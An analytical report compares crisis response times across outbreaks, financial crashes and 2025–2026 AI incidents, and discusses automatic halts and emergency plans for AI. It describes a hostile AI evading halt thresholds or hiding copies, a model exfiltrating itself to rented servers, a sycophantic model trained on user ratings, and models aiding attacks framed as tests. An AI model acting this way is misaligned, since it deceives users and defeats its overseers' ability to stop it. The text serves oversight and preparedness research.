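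This bias exists only because slow responses are more likely than fast ones to end in disaster. So someone who argues from the four cases that delay is dangerous should also accept that the cases probably exaggerate how common delay is. The ozone hole is a partial exception, since it is famous largely because governments succeeded.

Some successful responses are little remembered. Resolve to Save Lives publishes a series about them, *Epidemics That Didn't Happen*, which Global Health NOW (2026) has promoted. The organization has an interest in showing that its target works, and an outbreak that stayed small might have done so anyway.

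Uganda provides a closer comparison. In 2022, Sudan virus, another relative of Ebola, spread there for about six weeks before anyone confirmed a case, and the outbreak reached 142 confirmed cases. In May 2026, the country found its first Bundibugyo case six days after the patient crossed the border, notified the authorities the same day and completed the early response two days later. By 8 July it had 20 confirmed cases, only five of them infected in Uganda, according to Kayiwa, Bbuye and colleagues (2026), in *Early Action Review of Detection, Notification, and Response Timeliness*. The comparison is imperfect because the viruses were different and Ugandan officials in 2026 had heard informally about suspected cases across the border. The six days also exclude the outbreak's earlier spread in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Still, a list of famous disasters would omit a response like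 this.

Large samples only partly correct this bias, and they have an opposite bias of their own. An outbreak that nobody detects has no detection date, so the slowest failures are missing. The five countries in Bochner and colleagues' study chose which events to review, and officials assessed their own work. Most of the events involved familiar diseases such as measles, cholera and Lassa fever, for which health workers have tests and written procedures. The results are good evidence that institutions often deal with familiar threats within about two weeks, but much weaker evidence about threats that nobody has seen before.

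Detection times varied widely, even for familiar diseases. The median was six days among the events that Bochner and colleagues studied, but a quarter took 19 days or more to detect, and the slowest took 157. If cases doubled every three days, an outbreak found on day 19 would be about 20 times as large as one found on day six.

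## Market crashes and bank runs that outpaced deliberation

A health service that meets the 7-1-7 target can still take 15 days to respond to an outbreak. Some financial crises last only minutes or days, so the response has to be automatic, or someone must already have the authority to act. In 2010 an automatic five-second pause probably stopped a crash in American futures trading. In 2012 a trading firm with no such mechanism lost over $460 million in 45 minutes. Over one weekend in 2023, officials used existing emergency powers to protect a failed bank's depositors.

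### Five seconds in the futures market

At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, with share prices already falling on worries about European debt, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) summarizes the report on the events by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). The company used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, at any price. An earlier sale of the same size had taken the company more than five hours, but this one took 20 minutes.

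The program sold faster when trading volume rose, as if high volume meant there were plenty of buyers. Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms that use computers to buy and sell rapidly and rarely hold much for long. They began passing the contracts among themselves, which raised the volume without bringing in anyone who wanted to keep them, so the program sold faster. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, these firms traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. By then, orders to buy had shrunk to less than 1% of that morning's level, and the price had fallen more than 5% in four and a half minutes.

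Terrence Duffy, then executive chairman of CME Group, which owns the exchange, describes the last second in detail in *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* (2010). Many traders had placed stop orders, which activate automatically when the price falls to a chosen level. One order to sell 150 contracts at 1,062 pushed the price low enough to activate others. Another, at 1,059, pushed it to 1,056, where more stop orders were set to activate.

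The exchange's software was designed to interrupt this kind of chain. It pauses trading for five seconds if stop orders would move the E-mini by more than six points, about 0.5%. During the pause, traders can still place most kinds of orders and change or cancel existing ones. The software paused trading at 2:45:28. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose more than 40 points in three minutes.

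CME had an interest in praising its own software, but the timing is hard to dismiss. The large seller's program had sold fewer than half of its contracts by 2:45 and kept selling until about 2:51, while the price was rising. The two regulators' staff also concluded that a pause can give traders time to reassess. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee agreed the pause had worked well, but warned that five seconds might be too short after major news. A pause only delays the fall if prices are dropping because something terrible has happened.

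Other safeguards did less well. The market-wide trading halts never took effect, because at that time of day they required a 20% fall in the Dow Jones index, and it had fallen by just under 10%. Many trading firms' own automatic pauses went off at about the same time. Each pause was sensible for the firm that used it, but together they removed many of the buyers. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in shares of the consulting company Accenture at 2:46:10, and less than two minutes later they traded at one cent. Duffy thinks orders had moved to other exchanges that had no matching safeguard.

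Unusually, the exchanges could undo some of the damage. That afternoon their officials agreed to cancel trades between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices at least 60% away from the last price before 2:40, according to the SEC. They cancelled over 20,000 trades. Being able to reverse a harm lengthens the warning time, because the point of no return comes later. But the exchanges chose the 60% threshold after the crash, and someone who had sold at 55% below the earlier price had to accept the loss. Some firms had also traded less during the crash because they didn't know which trades would stand.

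On 10 June, 35 days after the crash, the SEC approved five-minute trading pauses for any S&P 500 stock whose price moved 10% within five minutes.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012, its order-routing software began sending millions of unintended orders. The main account of the failure is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

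A technician had missed one of Knight's eight servers when installing new code. That server still had code that the firm had stopped using in 2003, and a later change had disabled the part that stopped this old code once it had bought or sold enough shares. When the market opened at 9:30, 212 customer orders set off over 4 million trades. Knight lost roughly $10 million a minute until it stopped them.

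Starting at 8:01, an hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 automatic emails with an error message that pointed to the old code. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the monitoring tool did not display the limit, and nothing stopped the firm from sending orders after exceeding it.

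Knight also had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system. Staff looked for the cause while the system was still trading. In one attempt at a fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old code on those servers too.

Knight halted the trading 45 minutes after the first bad trades and about two and a quarter hours after the first email. A simple spending limit could have cut the delay to seconds, because disconnecting a system does not require anyone to understand what is wrong with it. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups. In October 2011 it had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks mistakenly traded on test data, but it fixed that system without checking whether others could make similar errors.

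### A run on Thursday and a guarantee on Sunday

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) mostly served technology companies and their investors. It had put much of their money into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose. On Wednesday 8 March 2023, it announced that it had sold $21 billion of these securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise new capital. Barr (2023), in *Bank Oversight*, describes how depositors took this as a sign of distress. Many of them knew the same venture capital firms, and talk of a run spread on social media. Depositors withdrew over $40 billion on Thursday, and the bank expected to lose another $100 billion on Friday. Together, these withdrawals would have been about two-thirds of its total assets at the end of 2022.

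Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, first heard on Thursday afternoon that Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) was under stress. That morning, SVB had told supervisors that its deposits were stable, according to Claims Journal's *Many to Blame for Silicon Valley Bank Failure, Fed Official Tells Congress* (2023). On Friday, California's bank regulator closed SVB and put the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) in charge. The FDIC reportedly held an auction for the bank on Saturday (timeline by the House Financial Services Committee Democrats, 2023). On Sunday, officials promised that all depositors, including those with more than the insured amount, could have their money the next morning (CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Treasury, Fed, and FDIC Issue Joint Statement*, 2023).

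Officials could act in three days because the law already allowed it. The FDIC must normally resolve a failed bank in the way that costs its insurance fund least. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor explains that the FDIC may set this rule aside if its own board, the Federal Reserve Board and the Treasury secretary, in consultation with the president, agree that the failure threatens the banking system. Both boards voted unanimously to do so, according to the FDIC (2023). The Federal Reserve also created a programme to lend to other banks against safe securities at their full face value. In 2008, by contrast, officials needed a new law for their rescue, and Congress passed it 18 days after Lehman Brothers went bankrupt.

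The FDIC estimated that the failures of SVB and Signature Bank, which closed that Sunday, would cost its fund $18.5 billion. About $15.8 billion of this came from guaranteeing uninsured deposits, according to Compliance Alliance.

These powers protected the depositors, but saving the bank itself would have required action much earlier. Near the end of 2021, supervisors issued six findings about how SVB managed its access to cash. They lowered its management rating in the summer of 2022. They had noticed weaknesses in how it managed interest rate risk in three successive annual examinations, but did not issue a finding on it until that November. In mid-February 2023, staff described SVB's risks to the Federal Reserve's governors. They were also planning another downgrade, but the bank failed before they finished it.

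The Federal Reserve later judged its supervision of Silicon Valley Bank "too deliberative" and too focused on gathering more evidence. Pressing the bank harder might not have saved it. The bank's attempt to repair its finances set off the run, and an earlier attempt might have done the same. But the losses would have been smaller before interest rates had risen so far, and depositors would have had less to fear.

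### What an automatic halt needs

An automatic halt stops a process without waiting for anyone to recognise the danger or decide what to do. It first needs a signal that a machine can measure before most of the harm is done. The futures exchange had such a signal, a six-point price move. Knight also had one when its positions passed their limit, but it had not connected that limit to anything.

Stopping must also leave people safer than carrying on, which requires knowing a safe state in advance. A futures market can safely stop for five seconds, but Chernobyl's emergency shutdown briefly made the reaction stronger. Automatically freezing withdrawals at a bank would also be unsafe, because business customers could not pay their staff, and depositors at other banks might rush to withdraw before their own accounts were frozen. *Much Money, Little Capital, and Few Reforms*, by Angeloni, Claessens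 and colleagues, instead recommends better emergency lending to cope with almost instant withdrawals.

Someone must also have the authority to restart the process and a way to tell when it is safe. Trading in the E-mini restarts on a timer, which works when the problem is a brief shortage of buyers. A timer would not have helped at Knight, because the faulty code would have resumed trading.

Finally, some halts will be false alarms, and people have to be able to tolerate the harm they do. Under the threshold rule from medicine, if a false halt does a thousandth as much harm as a justified one prevents, halting is worthwhile whenever the chance of real danger is above about 0.1%. A five-second pause can therefore have a very sensitive trigger, but closing a market for the day requires much stronger evidence.

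### China's four days of circuit breakers

China introduced automatic halts for its whole stock market at the start of 2016. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, moved by 5%, and for the rest of the day if it moved by 7%. BOFIT (2016), a research institute at the Bank of Finland, reports that the halts were meant to promote healthy market development.

On 4 January 2016, the first trading day of the year, Chinese share prices fell 5% and trading stopped at about 1:13 in the afternoon. Prices plunged again when trading resumed, according to CFA Institute's *China's Circuit Breaker* (2016), and the market soon closed for the day. On 7 January, both halts came within half an hour of the opening. Prices reached the 7% limit a minute after the first halt ended, DW reported. The regulator suspended the circuit breaker that evening, three days after its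 first use.

China's stock index was easy to measure and the rules for restarting trading were clear, but closing the market for the day was not safe for people who needed to sell. After the first halt, they knew that a further fall of two percentage points would trap them until the next day, so they had a reason to sell at once. In the United States in 2010, the first two thresholds for market-wide halts were ten percentage points apart. Analysts quoted in Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) thought China's thresholds were too low and too close together. China's regulator denied that the halts were the main cause of the slump, but accepted that they had done more harm than good.

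People disagree about how much selling the halts caused, since prices were already falling before either halt began. The episode is still a good reason to test a trigger on people who know about it. CME Group's *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers* describes a gentler design, in which overnight limits stop the price of stock index futures from moving more than 7% but let people keep trading within that range.

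### Which AI failures could an automatic halt stop?

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes automatic halts for AI, modelled on those in stock markets, power grids and nuclear reactors. He recommends them for accidental loss of control, such as AI agents that trigger one another's actions faster than people can intervene. When an AI system deliberately works against its operators, he prefers a series of increasingly severe measures that people authorise one at a time.

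The four requirements suggest a narrower use for automatic halts than his division does:

| Failure | Measurable signal | Safe state | Restart | Cost of a false halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company's agents spend or trade far too fast | Spending or activity limit | Disconnected | The company, once it finds the fault | Usually low |
| Agents at many companies set one another off | Only if someone can see their combined activity | Disconnected, unless essential services depend on them | Unclear who decides | Could be high |
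| A system conceals its aims or hides copies of itself | Unreliable | Only if every copy stops | Hard to know when it is safe | Depends on how much must stop |
| Society gradually becomes dependent on AI | No obvious threshold | None, if people can no longer manage without it | Unclear | Very high |

The first failure is much like Knight's, and companies could guard against it now. Gruetzemacher says more broadly that automatic halts can be introduced with fairly little political difficulty. That seems right for a limit on one company's agents, but doubtful for his larger examples, which include dividing up a national network and shutting down systems in several countries at once. He also counts gradual dependence as accidental, although it can develop over years without any sudden change that would trigger a halt.

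He accepts that automatic halts are generally unsuitable for shutting down critical infrastructure, because a false alarm could interrupt food, water and medical supplies for billions of people. He would consider them only with extreme thresholds, and only if people could no longer contain the system themselves.

Gruetzemacher wants tampering with the halt mechanism to disconnect the AI by default, and wants systems to restart in a restricted mode while people check them. The default would make the mechanism harder to disable, but would also let an attacker force a shutdown by tampering. That risk may be acceptable for a trading program but not for a system that helps run a hospital.

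A hostile AI system would be a harder case than China's stock market. Traders there weren't trying to defeat the halts, but knowing the thresholds gave them a reason to sell sooner. An AI system that knew which thresholds would trigger a halt could stay just below them. If it had copies elsewhere, halting it at one company might achieve as little as slowing trading in Accenture's shares on one exchange.

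## How fast companies and governments have responded to AI incidents

AI companies have fixed some faults in their own products within days. Governments have usually needed weeks or months to respond to harm from AI. When attackers run the software themselves, nobody has yet shown that a response worked. The evidence comes from five episodes in 2025 and 2026, none of them a catastrophe. In several, the company involved chose which dates to publish, so the response times are less certain than those for COVID-19 or Chernobyl.

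### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff monitored early use for two days and by Sunday had accepted that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation, which reduced the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version. Free users had it back by Tuesday 29 April, and paying users were due to get it later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

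OpenAI made its first fix three days after the rollout began and took about five days to withdraw the update. It could have acted before the launch, when some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Managers trusted those results over the testers and launched, which OpenAI later called the wrong decision.

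The trial with users was a poor check on this fault. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it thinks this helped make the model too agreeable. It also used such ratings to judge trials of new models. If people tend to reward flattery, a model that has learned to flatter will pass a trial that relies on their ratings. NASA's ozone team had similar trouble in 1984, when faulty ground readings gave it reason to doubt accurate satellite data.

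The update reached everyone within about a day, and each day it stayed online after that added roughly one more day's exposure. The harm therefore grew steadily rather than doubling every few days, as it would in an epidemic. A slow response would still have been bad, but a day's delay would have added about as much harm at the end of the week as at the beginning.

OpenAI could act quickly because it still had the old model, controlled the computers the model ran on, and didn't need anyone's permission to bring it back. Even so, the full rollback took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. The rollback couldn't undo anything people had already done on the model's advice.

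### Grok and the regulators

The social network X had just as much control over its chatbot, Grok, but took much longer to act. In late December 2025, users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and it posted the results publicly. According to Computer Weekly, the research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. It found that people wore "minimal attire" in 53% of the images, and 81% of these showed people who presented as women. Regulators also received reports of sexualised images of children.

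The images were public by about 25 December, when the researchers' sample begins, but we don't know from this when anyone at X first understood the problem. A safer starting point is 2 January, when India's government gave X 72 hours to deal with the images. On 9 January X limited image generation on the network to paying subscribers, who could still misuse it. By 15 January it said it had introduced measures to stop the Grok account from making intimate images of people. IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) adds that X promised to stop "undressing" real people only where this is illegal.

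X took 13 days from the Indian notice, or 21 from the start of the sample, to announce a fairly broad restriction. OpenAI made its first fix in three days. The two companies had similar technical means, so the difference was probably in how quickly each recognized that it had a problem. OpenAI's staff did not want the model to behave as it did, while X had deliberately given users an image editor and had to accept that a popular use of it was unacceptable.

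Governments differed from one another as much as the companies did:

| Authority | Action | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| India | Notice with a 72-hour deadline | 2 January |
| United Kingdom (Ofcom) | Contacts X | 5 January |
| Indonesia | Blocks Grok | 10 January |
| Malaysia | Blocks Grok | 11 January |
| United Kingdom (Ofcom) | Opens a formal investigation | 12 January |
| European Commission | Opens a formal investigation | 26 January |

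When X announced its restrictions, Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, welcomed them but kept its investigation open to find out what had gone wrong (Ofcom, 2026). *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*, by the law firm CMS, reports that the UK's Information Commissioner also opened an investigation. On 3 February, 22 days after opening its case, Ofcom set out the remaining steps, which included sending X a provisional decision. It also explained that the Online Safety Act, the law it was enforcing, has limits in how it applies to AI chatbots.

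Ofcom described itself as one of the first regulators in the world to act. This is fair if contacting the company counts as acting, but Indonesia and Malaysia had already restricted access to Grok before Ofcom opened its investigation. They could move fast because a block is crude and easy to lift, and both lifted theirs within a month. An investigation that can end in a large fine takes longer because the company must have a fair chance to respond.

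Judging regulators by the date of their final decision would also miss much of their influence. X announced its restrictions three days after Ofcom opened its case and within a week of the two blocks. IT Brief UK links the change to criticism from the British government and campaigners. We can't tell which of these pressures mattered most, or whether X would have acted anyway, but the threat of a decision may well have influenced X months before a regulator could have reached one.

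The restrictions could stop Grok from making new images on X but could not remove copies that people had already saved, so the harm to the people pictured could not be undone.

### Anthropic and the espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 the AI company Anthropic detected a group of hackers using its model Claude to break into organisations. It believes the Chinese government sponsored them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* says the group targeted roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Over the next ten days, staff worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as they found them, warned the affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities.

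The first bans came before the investigation was complete, which is consistent with the threshold rule for measures that do little harm if mistaken. A hacker who keeps his account for ten more days can do much more damage than a wrongful ban, which takes some access away from a customer who can appeal.

But the ten-day count started when Anthropic noticed the group, and some of the group's break-ins succeeded before the bans. Anthropic also had an interest in appearing vigilant, and few outsiders could check its dates.

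Anthropic told the public on 13 November, about eight weeks after it detected the campaign. Judging the response by the announcement date would make it look far slower than it was. Some of the delay was probably sensible, because an early announcement could have tipped off the hackers or exposed their victims. The delay also meant that other companies had to wait for the lessons unless Anthropic shared them privately. Anthropic largely chose the date, because California's requirement to report serious AI incidents did not take effect until January 2026.

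The bans removed the group from Anthropic's service but could not stop it from switching to another company's model or running one on its own machines.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

By the following summer, attackers had a tool that made it easy to switch between AI models. ARTEX is a free program that takes a goal in ordinary language and directs AI agents to carry out the steps of a break-in. Its developer said it was for penetration testing, in which the owner of a system pays someone to attack it and report the weaknesses. Greig (2026) explains in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* that ARTEX can use almost any AI model, including Claude and OpenAI's GPT.

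On 13 November, the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, which JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprints. The developer had released ARTEX in July, and criminals and other hackers had been using it since at least August. Some of them took less than three hours to go from choosing a target to gaining privileged access. They mostly used Chinese models, especially a cheap DeepSeek family that showed no visible resistance when they described the attack as a test. In South Korea, attackers took personal information about some 67,000 people from financial institutions.

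#### Japan

Japan was among the first countries to see the wave of attacks. On 8 October, JPCERT/CC, which coordinates the country's response to computer security incidents, published *直近で相次いでいる国内組織における不正アクセスに関する注意喚起* (2026), an alert about a run of break-ins and data leaks. It traced some of the attacking addresses back to early August, so the general alert came about nine weeks after the first recorded attacks. The centre said its information was limited and fragmentary because organisations were not sharing enough technical detail.

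The delay before anyone acted was shorter than nine weeks. On 14 August JPCERT/CC warned about a flaw that some of the attackers exploited in Metabase, a data analysis program. By October it could see that attackers were stealing from many organisations through many different flaws. That pattern took longer to notice than a single flaw because each victim saw only its own case.

After that, the government moved quickly. On 9 October, the National Cybersecurity Office sent ministries instructions to pass on to local bodies and companies, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Japan warns for increased vigilance against rising cyberattacks*. By 6 November, the government had announced an emergency package, according to SecurityWeek's *Japan Announces Emergency Cybersecurity Package Following a Wave of Attacks* (2026).

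The alert of 8 October did not mention AI. EconoTimes' *GMO Says ARTEX Was Used in Attacks on Japanese Companies* (2026) reports that a Japanese security firm did not confirm until 19 October that attackers had used ARTEX. Officials were right not to wait for this confirmation, because the advice to update software, limit access and delete old data is the same regardless of who or what is attacking. Similarly, staff at Knight Capital could have disconnected their trading system without knowing what was wrong with it.

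It is harder to say how much of the wave was due to AI. Hürriyet Daily News cites a count of more than 500 attacks in Japan by early October, compared with 473 in all of 2025 and 503 in 2024. That suggests a record year, but not a dramatic increase. Breach reports to Japan's privacy regulator rose much more sharply, from fewer than 200 a month in the spring to 830 in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The two counts measure different things, and some of the October reports may concern older break-ins that companies had only just found.

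#### Britain

In June, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance said AI would transform cyberattacks within months. On 3 November the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in cyberattacks in the near future. However, experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more weaknesses, according to Martin (2026) in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

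Three weeks later, on 24 November, the agency reported that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. If that date is right, the rise had begun about two months before officials described it as still to come. They may have learned of it between the two statements, as victims reported incidents and investigators recognised the tools. If so, the agency's good forecast in June did not help it detect the rise early.

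*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) summarises the NCSC's report, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, as finding that ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly everything the agency saw. This is encouraging, but it also means that the agency could not stop the attacks on its own, because thousands of organisations had to close their own gaps.

#### The United States

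The FBI first warned the public on 13 November, between 11 and 15 weeks after the first known abuse of ARTEX, depending on when in August the abuse began. It issued another warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), 22 days later, on 5 December. "Super Intelligence" is the American government's current term for AI of every kind. The December warning dates the campaigns it describes to October at the latest and tells readers to use it together with the November alert.

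On 1 December, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian federal networks, issued guidance on such tools. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) says that by November the agency had already responded to numerous incidents in federal, state and local government and in critical infrastructure. CISA declined to say how many federal agencies were affected, according to Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*. It also has not said when the first incident occurred, so we don't know how long it took to respond.

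Officials also had to avoid treating every outage as an AI attack, which would have wasted most of their effort. In the days around the alert of 13 November, Microsoft 365 went down, American flights stopped for hours and customers had trouble with several large banks. In *What is ARTEX?*, Stanton (2026) found that nobody had produced evidence linking these failures to the tool, and that companies had identified ordinary technical causes for several of them.

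#### Withdrawing a tool that others had copied

On 8 October, after reports of abuse, ARTEX's developer took it off GitHub, the website where he had published it. OpenAI had ended its problem by withdrawing a model, but removing ARTEX seems to have achieved very little, because people had already made copies and modified versions, and someone was selling a commercial version.

ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between 1 June and 24 November. Of these, 7,596 first appeared after the developer withdrew the program. The cumulative total therefore grew about tenfold in the 47 days after the withdrawal, doubling about every two weeks. Some of the panels belong to researchers and security testers, and publicity about the tool would have attracted more of both, so attacks may have grown at a different rate. If attacks did grow at the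 same rate as panels, they increased about sixfold between the withdrawal and the FBI's first alert 36 days later.

Greig describes Amazon research into groups that used ARTEX to steal the passwords and keys that give customers access to AI models. The groups used the stolen keys to pay for the computing they needed to find more. An AI company can cancel a stolen key, but the account belongs to a victim, and the thieves will have other keys.

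By early December, no agency had reported a fall in the attacks, so the response latency for this episode cannot yet be measured. No public body can respond to an individual break-in within three hours, so the FBI advises organisations to have their systems cancel stolen passwords and isolate infected machines automatically, and to let staff review the decision afterwards. These are sensible candidates for an automatic halt, because isolating one machine usually does little harm and a person can reconnect it. The NCSC also says that today's attack tools are noisy enough to detect easily, though it warns that future ones may be quieter.

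### The cryptography findings

The fastest official assessment in these episodes concerned a danger that had not yet hurt anyone. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, presenting results found by one of its unreleased models. This kind of encryption relies on hard problems about grids of points in many dimensions, and governments are adopting it because they expect it to resist quantum computers. Three papers support the security of some lattice systems. The other describes an attack on certain lattice problems that would run on a quantum computer far faster than cryptographers had thought possible.

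The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, judged in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the two main American standards of this kind. The panel expects the attack to improve and still advises organisations to keep moving to the new standards. Its report is also dated November, so the panel almost certainly saw the results before the public did. On 3 December, three days after publication, the US standards agency NIST said in its *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* (2026) that it had assessed the work and remained confident in its standards.

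Several things made this quick. A computer could check the proofs, so reviewers did not have to spend months looking for errors and could concentrate on the narrow question of whether the attack affects the systems people use. The few experts who could answer it already knew one another's work, and NIST had written the standards itself. Anthropic controlled when the results came out, which gave others time to prepare. In Wuhan and at Chernobyl, by contrast, the people who had to judge the danger lacked basic facts about it.

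Nobody had to close, recall or pay for anything, so nobody had a reason to delay accepting the panel's answer, either. If the panel had found that the standards were broken, the assessment might have been almost as fast, but the remedy would have taken years. NIST began looking for quantum-resistant standards in 2016 and published the first ones in August 2024. In guidance from March 2025, the NCSC gave British organisations until 2035 to finish adopting them.

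Some of the harm would also be impossible to repair by then, because anyone can record encrypted messages today and read them once an attack exists. If a message must stay secret for 20 years, it is too late to protect it once someone has recorded it, which may happen long before anyone breaks the encryption.

Officials were also worried that week about unpublished weaknesses in cryptography that people use now, which OpenAI and Anthropic had reported to the American government. American officials urged a faster switch to newer systems, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). In a joint statement on 5 December, the two companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to their models.

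This kind of secrecy allows time for repairs only as long as nobody else makes the same discovery. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that month, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), that no one can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If she is right, the companies can't control how long the warning time is, even though they can choose when to publish.

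### Who can stop the harm

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update begins, 24 April 2025 | First fix, 27 April | 3 days |
| GPT-4o update begins | Old version restored, 29 April | About 5 days |
| Indian notice to X, 2 January 2026 | X announces broader limits on Grok, by 15 January | 13 days |
| Ofcom contacts X, 5 January | Formal investigation, 12 January | 7 days |
| Anthropic detects espionage, mid-September 2025 | Staff finish mapping the operation | About 10 days |
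| Anthropic detects espionage | Public report, 13 November | About 8 weeks |
| Attacking addresses active in Japan, early August 2026 | General alert, 8 October | About 9 weeks |
| First known abuse of ARTEX, August | First FBI alert, 13 November | 11–15 weeks |
| AI-assisted attacks rise in Britain, September | NCSC report, 24 November | 8–12 weeks |
| Lattice papers, 30 November | NIST statement, 3 December | 3 days |

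The response times in the table mostly run until a product change for companies, but only until a published warning for governments, after which other people still had to do the work. Governments also dealt with the harder problems, because a fault that one company can fix by itself seldom becomes a matter for the state unless the company is slow to fix it, as with Grok. The table therefore doesn't show that companies are simply better than governments at responding to incidents.

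The speed of a response seems to depend mostly on whether one organisation can both see the harm and stop it. OpenAI and Anthropic could do both on their own systems. With ARTEX, the victims saw the attacks, the agencies saw some of the victims' reports, and the developer could withdraw only his own copy. Similarly, a company that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), as Moonshot and DeepSeek do, can release a safer version but cannot make anyone delete the old one. It therefore cannot roll back a model for its users as OpenAI did in April 2025.

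As the Grok case shows, a company that can fix a faulty model may lack the will to do it. Governments may be too slow to fix the model themselves, but they can give the company more reason to act by making it expensive to leave the model running.

Five episodes are too few to give a typical response time, and they are not a representative sample. Companies are more likely to publish incidents they caught and handled well, and the slowest cases are probably missing, as with outbreaks.

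The fixes in the quick cases also caused little disruption. OpenAI took five days to restore the old GPT-4o. The old version was ready, ordinary users could easily see the fault in the new one, and almost nobody wanted to keep it. Users lost a version they had had for less than a week, and the model did nothing to prevent its own withdrawal. Withdrawing a model that hospitals, banks and software companies had built into their work for a year would do real damage, and managers would want much stronger evidence first.

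## Plans, legal deadlines and exercises for an AI emergency

Mengesha and colleagues work out what a government would need in an AI emergency, using the example of a company that finds its unreleased model has copied itself onto computers rented from a cloud provider. Someone would have to detect the copy, and one agency would have to take charge, with the legal power to get information from the cloud provider and order a shutdown. Laws in Europe and California now require companies to report serious incidents, so officials should hear about some of them. It is much less clear who would take charge afterwards, or whether they could act in time.

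### Who would notice, and who could act

The company would probably notice the problem first, because outsiders can rarely see what happens inside its systems, but its own checks might miss it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for RAND, points out that detection depends on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with few independent checks. A model may also behave differently in a test than in use. When people download a model and run it themselves, there may be nobody monitoring it.

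Somani and colleagues also found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. A company could therefore detect the copied model on Monday and still be debating on Friday whether it was an emergency. In early 2020, officials in both Wuhan and the United Kingdom took most of the time before lockdown to recognize the emergency.

It may also be unclear which agency should take charge. The British government's risk register treats AI as a chronic risk, one that builds up over time. According to Mengesha and colleagues, this leaves Britain with only one active way to prepare for a sudden AI crisis, the National Capabilities Assessment, a review of 23 national response capabilities. In 2026 the government had a red team look for weaknesses in the assessment for the first time. But the government has not named a body to work out what different departments would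 need to do in an AI crisis.

The European Union has gone further in deciding who holds which powers. An amending law published on EUR-Lex gives its AI Office sole responsibility for many AI systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model. The office can inspect premises, demand explanations and order companies to correct a breach. If a company does not comply, the office can fine it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

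But ordinary enforcement is slow. The AI Office must send a company its preliminary findings before it formally decides that the company has broken the rules. If a national authority suspects a breach and asks the office to step in, the office has up to four months to say whether it will. European product-safety law lets authorities skip the usual hearing in urgent cases, so the office could probably move faster in an emergency, but how much faster is untested.

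### The reporting deadlines

Article 73 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to report serious incidents to national authorities. They must report as soon as they establish that the system probably contributed to the harm, and in any case within a set period after becoming aware of the incident. The first report may be incomplete.

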